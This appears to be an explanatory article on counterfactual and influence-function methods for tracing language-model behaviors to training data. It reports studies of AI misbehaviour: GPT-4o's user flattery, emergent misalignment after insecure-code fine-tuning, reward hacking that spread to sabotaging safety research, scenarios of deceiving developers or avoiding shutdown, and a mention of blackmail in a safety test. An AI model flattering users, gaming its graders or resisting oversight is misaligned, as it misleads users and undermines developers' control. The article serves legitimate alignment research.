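# Counterfactual Tests of Where AI Behavior Comes From

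## What is a counterfactual test of where a behavior comes from?

A counterfactual sensitivity test changes one input to an AI model's training or reasoning and measures how much a chosen behavior changes. Researchers use these tests to find out why language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, act as they do. An assistant may refuse a request or flatter a user even though no programmer wrote a rule for either behavior. It learned both from training on a very large body of text, and auditors want to know which text or training step produced them.

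OpenAI faced a question of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the flattery. That explanation is a guess about how the model would have behaved under different training. To test it, one would retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and compare how often each version flatters users. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

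### What training does to a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should have produced. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Activations are the numbers the model computes between input and output. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

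Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions along with the final model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining continues on a smaller curated mix, here 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026),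 whose experiments follow the same recipe up to DPO, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Nobody can retrain the model once for every training example, and much of the research on these tests is a search for cheaper methods.

### Three choices that define a test

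Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a training example by three choices. The behavior $B$ is a number computed from the model's response to some query $q$. The intervention $P$ is a change to training example $k$, such as deleting it or giving it more weight. The training process $T$ is the procedure that turns this change into an altered model. Influence is then the expected difference in behavior between the altered model and the actual one:

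$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the parameters of the actual model, trained on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ are those of the altered, or counterfactual, model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness, since two training runs on the same data seldom produce exactly the same parameters. A positive result means that the intervention increases the behavior. The sign is easy to misread when the intervention is a deletion. If deleting an example cuts the share of flattering replies from 40% to 25%, the influence of the deletion is −15 percentage points, which means the example had been increasing flattery.

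Changing any of the three choices changes the question, and Li and colleagues found that doing so can change the order of the examples even when every quantity is computed exactly.

A counterfactual test first needs a measure of the behavior, such as the number of flattering replies over a thousand prompts or the loss on a single flattering reply. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, which gradient-based methods require. But a training example can make one flattering sentence more probable without making the model more likely to flatter in general.

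The choice of intervention also affects what the test measures. Giving an example slightly more weight measures how fast the behavior changes around the current model, while deleting the example measures the full effect of its absence. A test can also remove a group of examples, which may have a large effect even when no single example in it does. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image-generating models, compares the full model with one trained as if an entire class of images or an artistic style had been absent.

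A model retrained from scratch and a finished model given one more training step have learned under different conditions. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) therefore treats the effect of removing data as relative to a training algorithm, rather than as an influence that an example has "in itself".

Three common methods differ in all these respects:

| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Process |
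|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any behavior of interest | Remove one example | Retrain |
| Influence function | Loss on a query | Give one example very slightly more weight | Re-optimize close to the finished model |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on a query | Give one example more weight | Take one training step |

Only leave-one-out, as specified here, involves retraining a model. The other two are forms of training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much each contributed to a behavior, and a score is weaker evidence than a changed model. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that "any behavior will necessarily have a most influential datapoint", so the existence of a top-ranked example proves nothing. Similarity doesn't prove influence either, since a document about flattery may closely resemble a flattering reply without having contributed to it. Researchers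 can check the ranking by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining, and seeing whether the behavior falls further than it does after removing the same number of examples at random (a random-removal baseline).

### Turning a value into a number

Refusals are easy to count, but it is less obvious what to count when the behavior is a value, such as honesty or respect for a user's independence. The working definition of a value here is a consideration about what is good or right that shows up in a model's choices or advice. This definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. It comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which examined 308,210 conversations in which the Claude assistant had to give more than facts. The study used a language model to label the values on display and found 3,307 of them. For example, if a user complains of a mismatch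 at work and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency", whether or not the assistant uses those words.

Labels of this kind depend on what people happen to ask, so a fixed set of questions is better for comparing two versions of a model. *Where do LLM values come from* uses 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favors each value, and the value with the higher grade wins. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula that rates chess players from their results, then gives each value $i$ a score $s_i$ such that its chance of beating value $j$ is $e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})$. A value that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of beating it. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses a simpler measure, recording whether a model takes a supportive,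 opposing or neutral stance on contested questions such as immigration.

The scores capture something stable, though more so in some models than in others. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, rankings of this type predicted choices outside the data used to fit them with between 62.4% (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 88.1% (xAI's Grok-4) accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. However, in the 43,960-query test, the answer that best expresses certain values is usually a refusal, and for many models the whole ranking correlates strongly with a general readiness to refuse. An apparent shift in dozens of values may therefore be a single change in how readily the model refuses.

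There is now fairly strong evidence that asking a model what it values or how it would act, though much easier than a counterfactual test, does not work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own measured behavior on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, subject by subject. When given a description of the situation, the models made predictions that correlated with their behavior at only +0.04. When shown the exact test questions, they reached +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. The models therefore seem to have learned how assistants usually behave and to know little about themselves in particular. Asking about "you" also biased the predictions in the model's favor, with estimates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower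 than for a generic agent. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time on every subject.

Questionnaires about values do not work much better. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological survey of values and then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit posts. The two value profiles correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants, so people also show a gap between stated values and choices. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the corresponding behavior. Even a perfectly accurate self-description would not answer the auditor's question, because it would describe what the model does, not what in its training led to it.

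### Four places to intervene, three questions to answer

A researcher can change the training data, the model's internal activity, the prompt, or the model's written reasoning. Changes to internal activity include ablation, which disables part of the network, and activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test whether it causes a difference between the runs. A change to the prompt might remove the user's stated opinion from a request for feedback. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can edit that text or use resampling, which has the model regenerate its text many times from a chosen point to see how the outcomes vary.

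Li and colleagues wrote their definition for training data, but its three parts also apply to other possible sources of a behavior, such as the prompt. To test one of these other sources, the researcher runs the same parameters again with one thing changed, so the process $T$ involves no training. Experiments on prompts can therefore cover thousands of cases in an afternoon, while experiments on pretraining data rarely compare more than a handful of models.

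Where you make the change also determines which question you can answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to training data, to components of the model and to features of the input. They argue that the three research communities use much the same mathematics and would gain from sharing it. They may well be right, but the three kinds of attribution answer separate questions that people often confuse: what in training produced a trait, which part of the network carries it, and what triggers it now.

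OpenAI's account of the flattering update touches on two of them. The ratings signal may have produced the flattery. OpenAI also saw that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. That memory acts as a trigger, because it reaches the model as part of its input. Switching memory off might reduce the flattery for one user, but it would not change the learned tendency. An experimenter who found the activations that carry flattery could perhaps suppress it for everybody and still not know which data had produced it.

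### The "but for" test and redundant causes

All these experiments rest on the old idea that one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to a remark David Hume made in 1748 and credits its best-known modern form to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 called a cause "something that makes a difference". Lewis later extended the theory to events that involve chance, where a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. That version suits language models because they may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test should compare how often a behavior occurs with and without the suspected cause.

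The test classically fails in cases of overdetermination, when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. If several assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, the victim would have died even if any one of them had not fired, so under the "but for" test none of them caused the death.

Suppose that a training corpus contains two sets of documents, A and B, and that either is enough to teach a model some trait. Four training runs would give these results:

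| Documents in the training data | Trait rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both reduces the trait by 50 points. An auditor who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the trait came from somewhere else.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives a different answer. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average gain. Adding A first raises the rate from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50 points, but adding A second gains nothing because B has already raised the rate to 60%. A's average gain is 25 points, and B's is the same by symmetry, so the credits add up to the full 50.

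This is an improvement, but the credits don't show how much removing one set would lower the rate. A different trait might have a rate of 35% with A alone, 35% with B alone, and 60% with both. The Shapley credits would again be 25 and 25, but removing one set would cut the rate by 25 points, whereas in the redundant case it would have no effect. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this point for two fully redundant contributors and counts it as a defect of Shapley credit. Whether it is a defect depends on the purpose. An even split seems fair for assigning responsibility, but someone who wants to get rid of the trait needs the table.

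The problem gets worse as redundancy grows. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which a model learns a pattern if its training data contains at least one example of it. With two or more examples of every pattern, the leave-one-out effect (the change in behavior after removing one example and retraining) is exactly zero for every example. The Shapley value divides each pattern's worth equally among its examples. If any one of 1,000 interchangeable documents were enough to teach the trait in the table, each would receive 0.05 points of credit, too little for any experiment to detect.

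Lewis thought that overdetermined effects were fairly rare, and he set cases like the assassins aside because people have no clear intuitions about them. Neither reason justifies ignoring overdetermination in AI training, where trillions of tokens of human writing will contain most common lessons many times over.

A case closely related to that of the assassins is preemption, in which a second assassin stands ready but holds fire on seeing the first one shoot. Something similar may happen in training. Once training on set A has produced the trait, the model already predicts the text of set B well, so the loss on B is low and training on B changes the parameters very little. Without A, training on B would have produced the trait. The final trait rates would be the same as those in the table, so the two cases could be distinguished only by examining versions of the model saved partway through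 training.

Filling in the whole table takes four training runs for two sets of documents. For twenty sets it takes $2^{20}$, or more than a million, so in practice researchers must guess which groups to remove together. If they guess wrong, the result looks the same as if the data had played no part in the behavior. Rosser and Lee found this kind of result in real models in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. For most of the habits they studied, from bold formatting to telling users "your feelings are valid", filtering out the data that seemed responsible and retraining had little effect.

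## What changes when a model is retrained on different data?

The most direct way to test whether some data caused a behavior is to train the model again with that data removed, added or altered. An experimenter trains two models that differ only in that data and gives both the same evaluation. The experimenter can then measure how the altered model behaves instead of estimating it.

If an experimenter deletes a tenth of the corpus, the retrained model may behave differently just because it trained on less text. Experimenters therefore usually replace the deleted documents with other text, so the test measures the effect of swapping one kind of document for another.

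The two models also differ by chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. To tell whether a gap between two conditions exceeds what chance alone produces, an experimenter needs several runs of each, with different seeds. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of all possible reassignments of the runs to the two conditions that give a gap at least as large as the real one. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 1/126, or about 0.008. With one run per condition, it is always 1. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times, but a pretraining experiment often has one run per condition because its budget allows no more.

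### More and less talk of AI in pretraining

Language models learn from many texts about AI, from plot summaries of *The Terminator* to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model told that it is an AI assistant might behave the way these texts portray AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. One run took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000.

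The researchers compared four models trained on different data. The first trained on the original corpus. For the second, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove text about AI (9.3% of the pretraining data) and replaced it with repeats of randomly chosen documents from the rest. The other two trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in forms such as news articles, papers and stories. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents, the AI took the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's it took the aligned one.

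The evaluation consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The evaluation measures how often the model makes the misaligned choice, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and are used to test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

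| Training data | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Before post-training, the results on the covered scenarios were consistent with the suspicion. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, and adding misaligned-AI documents raised it by 6. Adding aligned-AI documents changed the rate by far the most, and nearly all of that change carried over to the held-out scenarios. The misaligned-AI documents did not raise the rate on those scenarios.

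All four models then went through identical post-training (SFT and DPO). Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned-AI documents ended up with a misalignment rate 8 points below that of the unfiltered model, possibly because early exposure to bad behavior gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training may then suppress more easily. However, this model's misalignment had already dropped sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned-AI documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why. When they added such documents only at the end of training, in a tenth of the quantity, the rate rose to between 67% and 74% and was still about 45% after post-training, 10 points above the unfiltered model. The same kind of document therefore made the finished model better or worse depending on when it was used in training. Later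 training can also erase an effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that documents promoting compassion for animals gave a model an advantage that vanished after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* reflect variation between prompts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. With one seed per condition, the smaller gaps in the table deserve little weight, and a rise from 45% to 51% could well be noise. A drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be noise, especially since the same kind of aligned-AI document also had a large effect when the researchers added it only late in training or to the filtered corpus. However, they reported negative results for fiction about well-behaved AI.

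The forced choice is another weakness. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, so some of its 45% may come from choosing by position rather than content. Choosing between two written actions is also very different from taking one. Still, the evaluation does seem to measure something real, since models that the researchers deliberately corrupted by fine-tuning them on harmful advice scored much worse.

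The researchers wanted the keyword filter to catch all of 230 sample documents about misaligned AI or similar threats, and they accepted many false alarms to do so. It removed any document that contained "transformer" or "OpenAI", or that mentioned a robot along with "dangerous" or "goals". The discarded text included a news item about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The 14-point drop is therefore an effect of removing most writing about AI, and can't be credited specifically to the removal of frightening stories. The filtered model may also have learned too little about AI to lean strongly toward predicting good or bad behavior from it. Its answers on a personality test were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's, which made it look more narcissistic and psychopathic.

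### The same code with a different request

Fine-tuning experiments can control the data far more tightly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment.

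*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that narrow down the cause. One kept the users' requests and replaced the answers with secure code. Models trained on it stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause misalignment. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models also stayed aligned, so the insecure code is not sufficient either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the cause is the bad intent implied by giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user, which is absent when a teacher asks for it.

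Models trained on the teaching control can still be misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven seeds. Under the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and was 0.3% for GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result after adding only a short statement that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. The teaching context still greatly changed how the models behaved in ordinary conversation, but in at least one model it confined the misalignment to certain prompts, where the original evaluation could not detect it.

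### Which models, and how much training?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code on a larger scale. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% of the time after training on secure code. They then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and had another model grade the models' completions of neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with insecure code on both random seeds tested.

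Three more models showed the effect on one seed and not the other. The effect even reversed in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where training on insecure code made the model 0.33 points worse than training on secure code on one seed and 0.37 points better on the other. A single run could have produced either result. Larger models tended to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67), but this correlation is based on 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest.

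Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions of each model saved during fine-tuning. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task and avoided the misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task.

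That conclusion seems too strong. A version counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing no difference. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same evaluation, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of task performance. The evaluation may explain part of the contrast, because its questions are about harm and safety and so overlap more with bad medical advice than with bad code. Still, how much training a model can take before it becomes misaligned clearly depends on the data. An effect of insecure code should be reported with the model and the number of training steps, because the same dataset can produce a large effect or none.

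### Reframing reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the broader misalignment mostly did not appear. This technique is now known as inoculation prompting.

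This resembles the teaching control in that the bad behavior stays but its apparent meaning changes. The match is less exact, though, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, and a prompt that permits hacking also affects them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model on which insecure code had no consistent effect. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, in five runs per condition. Models that learned to hack without a prompt reframing the behavior became more misaligned. When the prompt stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that hacked were about as misaligned as models that never had. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw no such benefit,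 but most of their evaluations found so little misalignment that they drew no firm conclusion. The reframing prompt can also become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they tested the model with the same prompt, up to 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

Jose and Stastny next moved the reframing from the prompt into the training documents. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to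 0.36 for the other models. The p-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible with this number of runs.

The researchers think the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, though they tested only one model and one set of training tasks. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, made models that learned to hack show that trait. Whatever the mechanism, the same message reduced misalignment when it was in the prompt and increased it when it was in earlier documents. The model's stated approval of reward hacking did not predict this difference.

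### Changing only the wording

The experiments so far changed what the training text was about or what it implied. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) kept the subject fixed and changed the style. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 pairs for each of ten features of language. For example, one passage about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft mentions a "moral duty" to free it, while its partner mentions a "protocol". For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this with five seeds and two models, producing 200 fine-tuned models.

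They measured each model's stance with 50 questions. Every question has one answer $a$ that favors animal welfare and one answer $m$ that acknowledges the concern but decides against it. The preference score for a question $x$ is the difference in average log-probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\log p(a \mid x) - \frac{1}{n_m}\log p(m \mid x),$$

where $n_a$ and $n_m$ are the lengths of the answers. The two answers use nearly the same vocabulary about animals, a precaution that came from an earlier failure. Brazilek and Dunn had first measured how well the models predicted text about animal welfare, and moral language seemed to have a strong effect. It almost disappeared once they matched the vocabulary of the training passages, which suggests that the models had learned words such as "cruelty" and not a view about cruelty.

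With the better measure, nine of the ten features had a significant effect on Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller model. These are some of its average scores:

| Feature | Trained on passages with it | Trained on passages without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 |
| Moral vocabulary | 0.891 | 0.717 | +0.174 |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.064 |
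| Hedged language | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text passes on a position to the model when it takes one, but not when it only describes a scene. But the model scored 0.774 before fine-tuning, higher than most of the fine-tuned versions. Passages written with assertive certainty raised the score by 0.192 compared with tentative ones, which is the relevant comparison for choosing how to write a passage. They also lowered it by 0.086 compared with no fine-tuning, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to train on the passages at all.

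The effects were mostly weaker on the larger model, Mistral-7B. Certainty and hedging are nearly opposites, and on Llama they had effects of similar size in opposite directions. On Mistral, avoiding hedges still helped (by 0.095), but certainty made almost no difference (0.013). This makes it doubtful that the experiment measured assertiveness itself rather than the effect of the particular phrases in each set of passages.

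### Adding data is not the reverse of removing it

It is tempting to read these experiments backwards. If adding documents about aligned AI cuts misaligned choices by 36 points, then perhaps the misalignment was there because such documents were missing, and if adding insecure code makes a model misaligned, then removing it should cure the model. Neither inference is safe. Write $B(D)$ for the rate of a behavior after training on a dataset $D$, and let $A$ be a set of documents. For a corpus that lacks $A$, the effect of adding it is

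$$B(D \cup A) - B(D).$$

If a corpus already contains $A$, the effect of having it there is

$$B(D) - B(D \setminus A),$$

where $D \setminus A$ is the corpus with $A$ removed. The two differences start from different corpora. They are sure to agree only if documents of this kind have the same effect however many of them the model has already seen and whatever else it has read.

A small share of insecure code in the training data can produce nearly as much misaligned behavior as a large one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and harmless conversations, then tested it with a prompt that asked for answers in the form of code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to this prompt. The rate was 22.3% after training on a mix with 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on one with 90%. A developer who cut the insecure code from 90% of the mix to 20% would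 therefore remove most of the bad data but hardly reduce the misaligned behavior.

How much misalignment text about AI contributes also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out this text lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% for models trained on the ordinary corpus. When the corpus included added documents about aligned AI, the same filter lowered them only from 9% to 4%, and that gap had largely disappeared after post-training.

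Removing the data that seems most likely to cause a behavior sometimes has no effect. In an experiment from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers and learned to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for them. The researchers discarded any answer that a judge found misaligned or incoherent, about 15 to 20% of the total, before training the student on the rest. The Llama-based student still became misaligned at a rate of 39.6%, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Learning the teacher's probabilities for the remaining, harmless-looking answers was enough to make it misaligned.

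A fairer comparison would apply several interventions to the same documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) sets out a protocol in which researchers give a chosen set of examples more weight, delete it, or rewrite its responses, and do the same to a matched random set. They then check whether each intervention moves the behavior in the expected direction, and by more than the same intervention on the random set. Few studies of values have done this. For instance, some people argue that stories about evil AI taught Claude to attempt blackmail in a safety test. An experiment that adds more such stories can show that they can make a model worse, but researchers would need to remove the stories already in the corpus to test whether those had that effect.

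## How do influence functions estimate the effect of a training example?

Retraining tests only the documents a researcher thought to change, and a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of candidates. An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Applying it to every example produces a ranking that can suggest which ones to remove.

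The idea comes from robust statistics. In the 1970s Frank Hampel, Dennis Cook and others studied how much a single observation could change a fitted model, usually with very small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. To demonstrate it, they trained a model to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to the hospital, after removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four children left had returned, and the model misjudged many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

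### Deriving the formula

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Now give example $k$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)\right].$$

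Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels its original weight, which removes it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

This stays true as $\epsilon$ changes, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the result is

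$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta)=0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta)$. The chain rule then carries that movement through to a behavior $B$:

$$I_k=\frac{dB}{d\epsilon}=-\,\nabla B(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

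Removing the example should therefore change the behavior by about $-I_k/n$.

The training gradient $\nabla\ell_k$ describes how training on example $k$ would change the parameters. It is large when the model predicts the example badly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the gradient for a token contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. An example that the model has learned thoroughly can therefore get a score near zero, even if the model learned the behavior from it.

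The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a movement of the parameters. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the parameters much less in directions of high curvature, where even a small movement would raise the loss on other examples. The query gradient $\nabla B$ then gives the effect of the parameters' movement on the behavior.

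With this sign convention, a positive $I_k$ means that giving the example more weight increases $B$. Examples with positive scores therefore make a flattering reply more likely if $B$ is the reply's log-probability, and less likely if $B$ is its loss. Some papers, including that of Yu and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a positive score always means the example reduces the query's loss.

### Removing one number from an average

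The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter, $\theta$. We fit $\theta$ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimizing the average squared loss, so the best fit is the mean, 3. The behavior we measure is $\theta$ itself, and we want to know how it changes if we remove the 6.

- The loss on the 6 is $(6-\theta)^2$, so its gradient is $2(\theta-6)$, which is −6 at $\theta=3$.
- The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so $H^{-1}=1/2$.
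- The query gradient is 1, because the behavior is the parameter.

The influence is $-1\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-6)=3$. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the formula predicts a shift of −0.75. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −1.

The gap arises because the influence function is a linear estimate, while the exact solution, $\hat\theta(\epsilon)=3+3\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, is a curve. The influence function follows the curve's tangent at $\epsilon=0$, where the slope is 3, to $\epsilon=-1/4$. The curve is steeper on that side because removing the 6 also reduces the curvature of the loss, so the minimum moves further. Koh and Liang drop this change in curvature when they derive the formula. Keeping it changes $H$ from 2 to 1.5 and gives exactly −1.

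The error is tiny for the removal of one example among many. In a mean of 1,000 values, the estimated effect of removing any one of them is only 0.1% too small. But the estimate for removing a group is the sum of its members' scores, and when the group is 20% of the values, that sum is 20% too small.

Redundancy causes a much larger error. In the earlier example, two sets of documents were each enough to raise a trait from 10% to 60%. Giving either set slightly less weight changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero. Their influences add up to zero, but removing both sets would lower the trait by 50 percentage points. Calculating the derivative more accurately would not help, because the true derivative is zero.

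### Why the inverse Hessian is out of reach

When a model has two parameters, the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples, whereas with one parameter it only multiplies every score by the same number. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and the behavior is equally sensitive to both. Example P has a training gradient of −5 in the first direction, and example Q has one of −1 in the second. Without the Hessian, P scores 5 and Q scores 1. Dividing each score by the curvature in its direction changes P's score to 0.5 and Q's to 10.

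Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on a simple image classifier whose Hessian they could compute exactly, and the rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

An exact calculation is impossible for a large language model. The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. The number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

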